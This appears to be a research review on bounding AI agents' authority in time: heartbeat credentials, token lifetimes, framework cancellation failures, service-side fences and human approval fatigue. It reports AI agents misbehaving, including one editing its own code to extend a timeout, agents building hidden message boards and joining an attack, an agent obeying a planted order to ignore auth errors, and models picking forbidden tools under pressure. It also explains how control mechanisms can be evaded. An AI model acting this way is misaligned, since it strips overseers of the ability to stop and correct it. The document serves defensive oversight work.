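After the operator kills the parent, its sub-agents can keep working for at most W + Δ + ε, where W is the maximum age at which a service accepts a heartbeat, Δ is the interval between heartbeats and ε is the clock error. Deochake recommends an interval of 10 seconds and uses a maximum age of 30 seconds. A service then accepts a heartbeat during its own interval and the next three, so the limit is 40 seconds without clock error. The sub-agents can work for almost 40 seconds if the operator kills the parent just after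 a heartbeat, and for about 30 seconds if the next heartbeat was almost due. A clock error of one second raises the limit to 41 seconds.

The measured times were close to the predicted limits, at 39.2 seconds for a limit of 40 seconds and, with faster heartbeats, 7.8 seconds for a limit of 8. In one stress test with three levels of agents, the lowest-level agent kept its access for 8.16 seconds, slightly over the stated limit of 8 seconds, but the paper still counts this as a pass.

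Deochake describes the result as a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, which is the ratio of one hour to 40 seconds. The improvement would be about 22-fold over a 15-minute token and 7.5-fold over a five-minute certificate. The comparison also assumes that nobody revokes the OAuth token before it expires.

The tests with real models used a sandboxed team of software agents. When Deochake killed the controlling program, five workers with heartbeat credentials made 48 more tool calls over 11.9 seconds and then stopped, within the test's 20-second limit. Under OAuth, the same workers had made 175 calls by the time the measurement ended. In a test with 49 agents on four levels, killing the top agent cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds.

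Another test planted an instruction telling an agent to ignore authentication errors and continue. An agent restrained only by safety software in its own program obeyed and made 20 calls after its authority had ended. With heartbeats, the agent also obeyed, but the services refused all ten of its attempts. This is an advantage over asking the model to stop, because the refusal doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. An ordinary expired token has the same advantage, but with heartbeats the refusal comes sooner.

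The extra checks added 0.71% to the running time across five typical tasks, since the model itself took far longer to produce each answer. So computing cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. The conditions under which the limit holds are more demanding:

- Every service must have stored the parent's public key before it loses contact.
- The services' clocks must be roughly right. One that is 30 seconds slow stretches the limit from 40 seconds to 70.
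- The parent's signing key must stay secret. A thief who takes it can produce heartbeats indefinitely, and the company must then send word to every service over the network. Deochake would keep the key in secure hardware.
- Somebody must stop the parent. The protocol doesn't detect misbehaviour, so the total exposure is the time to notice plus the 40 seconds.

Deochake suggests giving the underlying tokens a long lifetime, such as 24 hours, because the heartbeat provides the real limit. But a service that has not yet added the heartbeat check could accept such a token for the whole day. A company moving to this system should keep its tokens short-lived until every service checks the heartbeat.

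#### What a lost connection costs

A service can't distinguish a parent agent that has stopped running from one whose messages aren't getting through. So with the recommended settings, even a team of agents doing legitimate work stops after 40 seconds without heartbeats. Deochake accepts this drawback because he considers refusal the right default when an agent could do irreversible harm, but he acknowledges that such interruptions would be unacceptable for some critical work.

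Occasional lost messages cause few problems. In a simulation of 100 agents in which 10% of heartbeats went missing, services wrongly refused 0.15% of legitimate requests when the maximum age was 30 seconds and 1.11% when it was 10 seconds. A longer maximum age therefore makes the system more tolerant of a poor connection but lengthens the wait after a shutdown.

These figures assume that each message is lost independently, but a real outage can block every heartbeat at once. In a second simulation, agents passed heartbeats to one another. When each agent forwarded them to three others, about 11% of agents never received any, however good the connections were. Forwarding to five solved the problem in that network, where no agents joined or left.

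A parent can also sign future heartbeats in advance and hand them out before a planned disconnection. The agents can then keep working while disconnected, but they can also keep working after a shutdown until the stored heartbeats run out. Deochake recommends storing only a few. An hour's supply would let agents work for up to an hour after a shutdown, as an hour-long token would.

### Lifetimes by level of trust

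Heartbeats apply one time limit to all of a parent's sub-agents. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, vary the limit according to how much the user trusts the agent. In their system, a user asks an authorization service to create a key for one of her agents and states the agent's trust level. The agent collects the key and uses it to log in to a website on her behalf.

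Each key has two time limits. The absolute limit is the latest time the agent can try to use the key. The relative limit is how long a session can last, counted from when the agent first gains access, before the website logs the agent out.

| Trust level | Absolute limit | Relative limit |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 day | 2 hours |
| Medium | 12 hours | 1 hour |
| Low | 6 hours | 5 minutes |

These are example settings, and Kim and Kim do not derive them from any measurement of risk. In five trials for each condition, the website ended every session on time, which shows that the mechanism works but not whether two hours is a sensible length. The low-trust agent first retrieved data an average of 138 seconds after it started, so a five-minute session leaves time for only a small task.

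The table gives more trusted agents longer-lived keys, but those agents also have more access. In the demonstration, a highly trusted agent could use the owner's address, phone number and card details to make a simulated purchase. Anyone who steals that agent's key gets the most access and the longest time to use it. A company worried mainly about theft might instead give the most powerful keys the shortest lifetimes. The table's order would make more sense for a company worried mainly about mistakes by an unreliable agent.

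The system's authorization service gives each key to an agent only once and rejects a second request for it. There is no refresh token, so a new key requires a new request from the user. This prevents the silent extension in step 5 but involves her more often.

### Would short tokens have stopped the Drift theft?

A large theft in August 2025 is a useful test of these mechanisms. Salesloft, which makes sales software, owned Drift, an AI chatbot for business websites. Drift held OAuth tokens that connected it to customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' client records. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the company's public security page, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub between March and June. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens.

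*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the incident, dates the data thefts from at least 8 August to 18 August. The intruder exported large volumes of customer records and searched them for passwords and access keys to other systems. The Hacker News (2025) reported Google's estimate that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August.

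Google's account doesn't include the tokens' lifetimes. If the access tokens had lasted 15 minutes and the intruder had copied only those, all at once, he could have reached only a few customers before they expired. To continue for ten days, he would have had to keep going back into Drift's systems for new tokens, risking discovery each time.

But The Hacker News reports that the intruder stole refresh tokens too. He could have exchanged a working refresh token for a new access token every 15 minutes, just as Drift did. Ten days of continuous access to one customer would have taken 960 exchanges, which a simple script can handle. In that case, the short-lived access tokens would have given investigators more log entries but would not have limited the theft.

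The intruder might still have needed the app's own secret key, which authorization servers often require along with a refresh token. Salesloft later replaced the keys it managed centrally and said that this invalidated the affected tokens and kept him from getting back in. It is unclear whether he already had those keys. The investigators found that he had taken secrets from the settings where programs often store such keys, but the published summary doesn't list what he took.

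Limiting the lifetime of the refresh tokens themselves would have helped more, but perhaps not by much. The first known theft was on 8 August, and the tokens were revoked twelve days later, on 20 August. If each token had lasted a fixed thirty days and the thief had held a random selection of them from 8 August, about 40% would have expired before the revocation, and the average exposure would have fallen from 12 days to 9.6. An eight-hour limit would have ended the thief's access the same day, but an administrator at every customer would have had to reconnect the chatbot three times a day.

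Heartbeats would have helped if the intruder had copied credentials once and left, because the copies would have stopped working within a minute. But if he had stayed in Drift's systems, he could have copied each new heartbeat too. Deochake tested a similar case where a thief held a sub-agent's key and a heartbeat. The thief could log in alongside the real agent while the parent was running, and lost access 13.2 seconds after the parent's revocation.

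The theft seems to have ended before anyone revoked the tokens. Krebs on Security (2025) notes that Salesloft's first warning, on 20 August, asked customers to reconnect Drift but did not tell them that someone had stolen tokens. To reconnect, each administrator had to log in and approve the link again. Customers who had connected Drift to other products with API keys also had to replace those keys at the other companies, because Salesloft couldn't withdraw them. The passwords and cloud keys that the intruder found in the exported records had their own lifetimes, which the revocation on 20 August did not affect.

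Expiry might have mattered more earlier in the attack. The intruder used GitHub personal access tokens, another kind of credential, to explore Salesloft's code and look for secrets. Salesloft has since stopped using these tokens for access and has shortened sessions on its internal systems. Its September update did not explain how the intruder first got into the GitHub account, as CyberScoop pointed out, so outsiders can't tell whether shorter-lived GitHub credentials would have prevented the rest of the attack.

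### What official guidance says about lifetimes

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the US government's security guidance, has not set a lifetime for AI agents' credentials. In a February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues, NIST asked for advice on how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys. It also asked whether an agent's identity should last only as long as its task, and whether permissions can change when the agent gains new tools. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a summary for a conference talk dated 10 November, reports more than 600 formal responses.

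For existing standards, the concept paper cites NIST's general work on tokens. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) is a draft for US federal agencies and their cloud providers, written after several attacks that used stolen or forged tokens. It sets a baseline for how long tokens should remain valid and allows flexibility where a system has other protections, such as revocation or a way to detect compromise. This agrees with the calculation above, in which a longer lifetime adds little risk if the company can detect a compromise and revoke the token quickly.

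Some designers hope to rely on device binding, which ties a credential to a secret key on one device so that a copy is useless elsewhere. NIST's digital identity guidelines permit this for login sessions but require services to enforce the time limits even when the holder proves that it has the right secret. The principle fits agents well, though the rules were not written with them in mind. Device binding can stop a thief from using the database agent's token on his own computer, but it does not stop the agent itself, which has the right key and may be working on a job that the company has cancelled.

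AARC's *Recommendations for token lifetimes*, written for scientific computing networks, reports that users, system operators and security experts disagree about the best lifetimes. It considers how well the holder protects a token, how much harm losing the token would do and what other safeguards exist.

The case for longer token lifetimes is weaker for agents that delegate. If a bank of web servers can revoke a token within seconds, a long lifetime is fairly safe. But if an agent has passed narrower copies of its token to sub-agents at other companies, revoking the original may not revoke the copies, according to South's whitepaper. An agency that extends a token's lifetime because it can revoke the token should therefore check that it can also revoke every credential the agent can hand out.

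## Does the work stop when the time is up?

Once its authority has expired for good, the database agent can't make new requests to the database servers, but its program may keep planning, retrying or calling other tools until something ends it. A task cap ends the run automatically, but work the agent has already started may continue.

### How developers set a task cap

A cap can limit running time, the number of steps or the length of a session. A step is usually one turn of the model and the tool calls it requests. A session lasts as long as the agent's working environment, including its temporary files and open connections, stays available. It may span several tasks and long idle periods.

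Suppose the company allows the database agent eight hours and 500 steps. If a few bulk copies take hours each, the agent will reach the time limit with most of its steps unused. If it keeps repeating a failed login once a second, it will run out of steps in under nine minutes. Both limits also have to cover any sub-agents, because ten sub-agents with a fresh allowance of 500 steps each could take another 5,000 steps.

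Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the model and its tools, and frameworks offer different limits. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) reports that the tested versions of LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in time limit for a whole run, so developers had to impose one from the surrounding program. CrewAI had a maximum execution time, and OpenAI's Agents SDK had a time limit for individual tools. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives each task a lease, a deadline and a quota, and applies these limits to its sub-tasks.

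When a run reaches its time limit, the framework typically returns an error to the program that started it. That program may save the partial result, prompt a person for a decision or restart the run. Automatic restarts can undo the cap, just as a refresh token undoes an hourly expiry. A job with an eight-hour limit that restarts whenever it times out can run all year, so the company also needs to limit total running time across restarts.

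### What six frameworks did at the limit

When a deadline passes, a framework may stop waiting for a tool without stopping the tool. An asynchronous Python tool regularly hands control back to the program running it, which can then cancel it. A tool on a separate worker thread doesn't hand back control this way, so it can keep running and write to a database after the framework has reported a timeout.

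Khan tested six frameworks for this problem. Each test ran a very small workflow with ordinary functions in place of an AI model, so that the result depended only on the framework. The tool wrote a log entry at the point where a real action could no longer be withdrawn. Khan decided in advance that a timeout failed if the entry appeared after the framework had reported the timeout, and that a cancellation failed if the entry appeared after the caller had seen the run cancelled.

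| Framework | After cancellation | After a timeout |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Threaded tool still acts; asynchronous tool stops | Tool still acts (deadline set from outside) |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Threaded tool still acts | Tool stops |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Threaded tool still acts; asynchronous tool stops | Tool still acts (deadline set from outside) |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Threaded tool still acts; asynchronous tool stops | Asynchronous tool stops; the SDK refuses to put its time limit on a synchronous one |
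| CrewAI | Threaded tool still acts | Caller waits past the deadline, the tool acts, and only then does the error appear |
| LangGraph.js | Even an asynchronous tool still acts | Tool still acts |

All six let some action through after a stop, and the results were the same in at least three separate computing environments. The differences between them show that a framework can avoid some of these failures. OpenAI's SDK does so by refusing a combination it can't enforce. LlamaIndex passed the timeout test, but Khan also found a user's report of a LlamaIndex handler that ran to completion after its run was cancelled or timed out. Passing one small test therefore doesn't guarantee that every tool will stop.

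Khan ran similar tests on Temporal, which keeps a durable history of long-running jobs so that they can resume after a crash. Temporal avoided repeating finished work, but a tool that missed its deadline still acted afterwards. A cancelled tool carried on unless it had been sending heartbeats, because Temporal delivers the cancellation in its replies to heartbeats.

#### Actions during an approval pause

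Khan's most serious finding is that when an agent checks in with a human, the framework pauses only the branch waiting for the answer, while other branches in the same step continue. Suppose the database agent asks the engineer to approve the switch to the new server and, in the same step, deletes the old copies of the tables. If she refuses the switch, the old copies will already be gone.

In all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action, some actions took effect while the request was pending. CrewAI is not one of the five because it asks for feedback only after the tool has run. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that ran in parallel with the approval request in the same step took effect during the pause, while none of the 694 actions scheduled for later did.

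Khan then ran four real models on three tasks likely to trigger the fault. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate was 44% for GPT-4o, 19% for Llama 3.3, 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for a DeepSeek model. Whenever a model requested the two actions together, LangGraph carried out the second one without waiting.

The rate in ordinary use is unknown and may be much lower. On a customer-service benchmark that Khan did not write, two models had 71 opportunities to combine an action needing approval with a harmless lookup and never did so. However, GPT-4o sometimes requested two consequential actions at once. Khan also collected thirteen public reports of related failures, including repeated actions and failed cancellations, but none describes an action taking effect while a person was deciding.

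### A gate between the tool and the action

Khan's proposed repair, called SoundGate, is a separate program that every tool must consult before it does anything with an outside effect. The tool submits an identifier for the run and another for the action, and the gate goes through these checks in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this action, it refuses the duplicate.
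3. If a person has rejected this action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

A thread that survives the end of the run can therefore keep computing, but its write fails the first check. The gate can't recall an action it released just before the cancellation, or free a caller stuck waiting for a slow tool.

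None of the five checks tests whether time has run out. To stop the database agent at 02:00, the scheduler would have to send the gate a cancellation then, and if that message got lost, the gate would keep releasing actions. An expiry time on the credential would prevent this. Khan does add a timer for approvals. If nobody answers within a set period, a small helper program rejects the request, and a late approval has no effect.

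With the gate in place, no action got through during a pause in the same 1,200 runs. The gate also blocked the other failures that Khan had found across the six frameworks. In twenty customer-service tasks with automatic approval, it let all twenty legitimate writes through, typically adding about one millisecond to each. A version that first saves each decision to disk took roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds, which is still short compared with the time a model needs to choose its next action.

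The result depends on every tool going through the gate. The connecting code is only 22 lines of Python, but Khan says the harder work is finding every tool with outside effects in a large codebase. On Linux, the operating system can block all network connections except the one to the gate, so a forgotten tool fails visibly instead of acting unchecked. Files and other local channels need further restrictions. Khan designed both the tests and the repair, and the repair has not yet been tested on a large company's tools.

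### Work that other services have already accepted

A gate can refuse what a late thread submits, but another company may already have the job. The database agent, for example, requested a table copy at 01:55, five minutes before its access ended. The cloud provider checked the token, which was still valid, and queued the job. At 02:20 a worker runs the job with the provider's own credentials, so it does not need to check the agent's token. Expiry takes effect only when a service checks the credential, and the only check here came before 02:00.

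Zhu and Wang use their example of a late queued action to show that cancelling the task, revoking its token and ending its process may not stop the work, even together. In the full version, the remote worker serves two approvals, A and B, and the work under A has also reserved something with a provider. After all three steps, the worker reads the queued message and turns the reservation into a completed action.

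All three signals were accurate, but none of them applied to the message already in the queue. The cancellation response meant that the host had accepted a request to stop the task. The revocation meant that the issuer no longer honoured one token, and the exit meant that one process had ended.

Shutting down the worker would stop the message, but it would also stop the work under B, which is legitimate. In *VERA*, Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) replayed 500 recorded LangGraph runs and found 320 cases in which withdrawing everything below a cancelled delegation would have cut off a shared agent that still had valid authority from elsewhere. If the cloud provider's worker also made the company's nightly backups, stopping it would endanger the data the company wanted to protect.

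#### A fence inside each service

Zhu and Wang's solution is to check the approval again when a service is about to act. Each approval has a version number, and every job started under it carries that number. A shutdown then has these steps:

1. The issuer retires the number, so nobody can obtain or delegate new authority under it. It also records which messages are already on their way between services.
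2. Each service puts up a fence, a lasting rule to refuse any new action that depends on the retired number, even if the job was already in its queue.
3. Each service reports the actions that it accepted before its fence went up.
4. A coordinator accounts for every message in transit, because two services can both have empty queues while a message is travelling between them.
5. Shared work may continue only if it switches to another current approval that is sufficient for exactly the same operation.

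In the database example, the worker would reach the copy job at 02:20, and the provider's fence would block it. The backups could continue under their own approval.

Zhu and Wang call the end state, in which no listed service can take a new action that relies on the retired approval, "root-scoped quiescence". The root is the original approval from which the rest of the authority came. The coordinator certifies quiescence only if every service has supplied its evidence. If it has evidence that work remains, it reports that the approval is not yet quiescent. If evidence is missing, it reports that the result is indeterminate, however long it has waited.

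The researchers tested the design on 17 cases. A child process scheduled an action before the operator intervened and tried to carry it out afterward. Cancellation alone did not stop the late action in either of the two cases that used it, nor did retiring the approval without a fence. With the fence, the service refused the action in both basic cases, after a restart, and when a process tried to act on information it had loaded before the shutdown. The other cases covered problems such as missing evidence and repeated requests. A separately written checker produced the same result in all 17 cases and rejected 44 records that they had deliberately altered.

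The late action was the same each time, so the comparison is good evidence that the fence stopped it. But the test ran locally with simulated services, and the researchers had fixed the expected outcomes beforehand. They also didn't run the cases for process exit and token revocation, and instead argued from definitions that both would fail.

The guarantee also covers only the services on the coordinator's list. If one of them can't install a fence or prove what happened to its jobs, the result is indeterminate. Other work may continue, the task may be unfinished, and actions that a service accepted before installing its fence remain in place.

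#### When the order to stop doesn't arrive

A service must also receive a revocation before it can block the agent's calls. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested this with two receivers that each passed revocations on to four gateways, which are programs that check an agent's authority before passing its calls to a tool. The researchers cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so the sender had good reason to think the delivery had worked.

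The four cut-off gateways then allowed all 112 of the 225 calls that were assigned to them. The result was identical in 30 rounds on each of two separate installations. The share of almost 50% comes from how the researchers divided the calls and does not measure how often such faults occur. The result shows why an operator should wait for the gateways to confirm a revocation, and check that the actions have stopped, before calling it complete.

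An expiry time has an advantage here because the gateways would have had it in advance. The company could attach "do not start after 02:00" to the queued database copy. A provider that supported this would refuse to start the job at 02:20 even if its connection to the company had failed. The company would then need revocation only to stop the job earlier.

### Stopping halfway

Suppose the fence works and everything stops at exactly 02:00, with 160 of the 200 tables on the new server. If the agent deleted each original after copying it, the company's records are now split between two machines. An order on the new server may refer to a customer whose details are still on the old one. The table being copied at 02:00 may be incomplete on both. The company can't take orders in the morning with its records in this state.

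A better plan is to copy all the tables first, keep using the old server, and switch over at the end. The state before the switch is then a safe stopping point, where the work can stay for hours or days without harm. If the run ends at 02:00, customers still use the old server and nobody depends on the incomplete copy. This plan requires extra storage, and the agent has to copy any records that change before the switch.

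The switch itself may still be unsafe to interrupt. The agent should start it only if enough time remains for both the longest the switch could take and the longest it could take to undo a failed attempt. If the switch can take up to five minutes and undoing it up to ten, the agent should start no later than 01:45 for a 02:00 limit. The scheduler can enforce this by refusing to start the switch after that time.

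#### Checkpoints that repeat work

A checkpoint is a saved record of progress from which a later run can resume. If the database agent saves one after each table, it loses at most the work on one table when interrupted. But resuming can repeat an action. Khan found that both versions of LangGraph restart an interrupted step from its beginning. If the agent adds customer records to a table and then asks for approval within the same step, it adds the records again after the engineer approves. In Khan's tests, LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's SDK kept the completed work and did not repeat it.

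Developers can reduce this risk by putting the question and the action in separate steps. They can also give each action a fixed identifier so that the service refuses a second attempt. The order in which the framework saves its records also affects the risk. Khan reported a LangGraph fault in which, after a crash while saving a checkpoint, one machine repeated an action and another resumed correctly.

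#### A grace period for clean-up

When work can't always stop at a safe point, a company can set two limits. The agent may not start new work after 02:00, and the scheduler ends the process at 02:10. Between those times, the agent may finish or discard the table it is copying, save a checkpoint, withdraw queued jobs and report what remains. The grace period should be long enough for the slowest of these tasks under normal conditions, but not much longer, because that would just move the deadline.

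The credentials have to limit the agent to clean-up, since an agent with full access could use the ten minutes to copy more tables. The fence also makes a separate credential necessary, because a service that refuses everything under the old approval will also refuse to delete a half-copied table. Zhu and Wang treat undoing earlier effects as separate work with its own authorization. At 18:00, the engineer could approve a clean-up credential that works only from 02:00 to 02:10 and can't delete anything on the old server.

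It also helps to stop only the work that needs to stop. Zhan and colleagues tested this on a running smart-home service whose assistant had read a faulty device schedule. Blocking the schedule by then still let through 13 bad lamp commands per run. Blocking every device command prevented those, but also stopped ten correct commands from an unrelated program. Their system traced which tasks had used the schedule and stopped only those, which prevented all the bad commands and let through all ten correct ones. Unlike with a fault alarm, the operator knows in advance when a time limit will take effect, and can arrange separate approval for unrelated work before then.

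### Who holds the clock

A time limit only works if the agent cannot change it. In 2024, Sakana AI's AI Scientist, an agent for running machine-learning experiments, tried to edit its code to extend a timeout when its experiments took too long. The weapons draft's clause against systems changing their own mission parameters addresses the same risk.

The database agent's timer should therefore run outside its process, under an account that the agent can't use. Even then, an agent with permission to create scheduled jobs could start a new one at 01:59 with another eight hours to run. The company can prevent this by attaching the deadline to the engineer's approval and making every job and sub-agent inherit it.

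In Zhan and colleagues' system, a program on each machine enforces the limits from outside the agent. The agents have no device credentials, so they must ask this program to act for them. It checks each registered action again just before carrying it out, and uses the same lock for actions and stop commands. An action fails if the stop command gets the lock first; otherwise it goes ahead and is logged as preceding the stop. This protection works only if the enforcing program is sound and the agent has no other route to the devices.

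Stop commands also take time to arrive. The slowest 1% of commands to the busiest site in the main tests took at least about 2.3 seconds. That delay hardly matters for an overnight copy, but some agents can make hundreds of calls in that time. A service that already has the deadline on record can refuse those calls without waiting for a message. The scheduler is still useful for ending the process and saving computing costs, but the service that carries out the action has to enforce the deadline.

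Stopping one run also doesn't prevent the next one from doing the same thing. Zhan and colleagues cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, used a shared software repository as a message board. Monitoring flagged the activity, but its significance wasn't apparent, and the run continued. OpenAI later halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, newly started agents had built another message board, and about 700 of them later joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

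### How agents behave near a deadline

Deadlines may change an agent's behaviour before they take effect. *PropensityBench* (2025) gave models simulated tasks with both a permitted and a forbidden tool, then put them under increasing pressure, such as from deadlines or scarce resources. The models chose the forbidden tools more often as the pressure rose. This is a reason to expect shortcuts when time is short, but the overall result doesn't isolate the effect of deadlines, and newer models may behave differently.

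In a newer test of what agents do after their authority ends, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, ten file and database tasks and revoked its authority after the first tool call. When all the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 further attempts across twenty runs, and every one failed. When some gateways had missed the revocation, it made 344 further calls, 145 of which changed files or data. These totals suggest that the refusals ended most runs quickly. But the test revoked authority without warning, so it doesn't show how an agent behaves when it can see a deadline approaching.

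Hiding the deadline from the agent would remove that pressure, but the agent then couldn't plan for a safe stopping point. Santos-Grueiro found that timely notice prevented most unauthorized actions in three of five models, which is another reason to tell the agent. Instead of hiding the deadline, the company can use safeguards that a rushed agent can't bypass. With ten minutes left, the database agent might skip comparing the old and new tables. If the new server can't go live until a separate program has made that comparison, skipping it wouldn't save the agent any time.

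## Do people judge carefully when they are asked again and again?

When an agent's token expires or its task reaches the cap, a company can have a person decide whether the agent may continue. The protection this gives depends on how carefully that person decides, and people who answer many such requests may become less careful. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents. Before running a command or changing a file, a coding agent often shows a permission prompt and waits for the user to approve or refuse that one action.

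### A dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on several subscription plans so that its coding agent, Claude Code, no longer asked for approval of each action. In the new default, auto mode, a second AI model checks actions before they run and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change, including an experiment on how well people review approval prompts.

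Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

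Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone.

These figures cover only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the testers refused. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own staff. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user authorized. In that post, Anthropic warned against treating auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The share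 of dangers a classifier catches does not settle whether it may replace a person at all.

The testers did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same throughout.

Approval fatigue could explain this result, but so could differences between the testers who saw the dangerous prompt early and those who saw it late. Anthropic does not report whether the prompt's position was random, or how many testers saw it late. Suppose half the testers are careful, catch 30% of dangerous commands and work too slowly to reach 50 prompts, while the other half work quickly and catch 5% throughout. Testers would then catch 17.5% of the dangerous commands that appear early, when both groups see them, and 5% of those that appear late, when only the quick testers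 do. These rates almost exactly match Anthropic's, even though no tester in the example became less careful.

Choosing the position at random wouldn't fully solve this problem, because a tester still has to get through 50 prompts to count as a late case. The vendor could instead assign each tester a position in advance and keep everyone working until they reached it. It could also show each tester several dangerous commands at different points, although people would probably become suspicious after noticing one.

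The overall result is harder to dismiss, since 910 of 1,053 people approved a clearly dangerous command. But Anthropic designed the comparison and sells the alternative it was testing. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had no files or customers to lose, so they may have been less careful than the engineer would be with her company's database. On the other hand, knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful.

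The experiment also tested single actions rather than timed check-ins. A tester could recognize the danger by reading one command, but an engineer whose agent asks for another four hours has to judge what the agent has done so far and what it might do next.

### What users do with their own projects

Anthropic's data comes from ordinary use rather than an artificial setting. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier post. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work.

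Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed altogether. Users could respond to a reauthorization requirement in the same way. If the engineer finds an hourly question annoying and can write a rule that answers it, that rule will restore the silent renewal the company wanted to prevent.

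Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval and auto mode, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

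These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so comparing the overall risk also requires knowing how often the safety systems flag each kind of session. If they flagged auto-mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be more common overall in auto mode, despite the lower percentage. Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems by hand, so the manual sessions may have included more work in which serious harm was possible. The comparison gives no sign that manual approval is safer, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

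### Why do people approve almost everything?

An approval rate of 97% could mean that most requests are safe, that reviewers have grown tired of checking, or that they don't have the information to judge. If the requests are safe, little is wrong. Tired reviewers need fewer requests, but asking less often won't help much if reviewers still don't know what they are approving.

#### Most requests are safe

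If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of requests, and someone who approves everything without reading will approve 100%. The approval rate is therefore a poor measure of how carefully people review. To measure that, researchers need requests that they know people should refuse, which is why Anthropic's planted command is more informative than its 97% figure.

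The higher rejection rate for plans is also hard to interpret. It shows that many users read some of what Claude Code asks them to approve. But users may reject a plan because they want a better one, even if nothing in it is dangerous. Plans may also come up less often than permission prompts, so users tire of them less, and a plan is usually easier to understand than a shell command.

#### Reviewers grow tired or complacent

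*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in responses to a US government consultation. Microsoft argued in its response that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit fatigue by flooding people with requests or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

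Longer-term evidence comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people over about seven months in 2025 as they reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub. Each person reviewed at least ten changes. They approved 30.1% of the changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths of the reviews.

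The reviewers may have learned that the agents were reliable, or the agents may have improved. Yu and colleagues tried to rule out several other causes. The typical change did not get smaller, so later reviews were not obviously easier. Approval of changes written by humans in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. The rise in approval of agents' changes also followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date.

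Yu and colleagues conclude from the fall in comments that declining scrutiny fits the data better than justified trust alone. This inference is weaker than it looks, because if the code improved, equally careful reviewers would also find less to comment on. They did not directly measure code quality, and they acknowledge that better code would make the extra approvals reasonable. Counting the faults later found in approved changes would help test the conclusion. If reviewers became careless as they gained experience, the changes they approved later should contain more faults than similar changes they approved earlier.

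Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people who answered fewer prompts judged each one worse, which suggests that fatigue is not the whole problem. In the experiment, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action and blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones.

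Another group first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing whether to allow each kind, forbid it or have the assistant ask. They mostly chose "ask", and saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. However, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every prompt.

The two groups differed in more than the number of prompts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fatigue. People who had written rules saw only the actions that their rules sent back to them, and writing a rule might have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. A user might also welcome some unrequested actions, and 88% of the group that saw every prompt let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Still, the experiment gives reason not to assume that fewer prompts will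 get more careful answers.

#### Reviewers lack the information to judge

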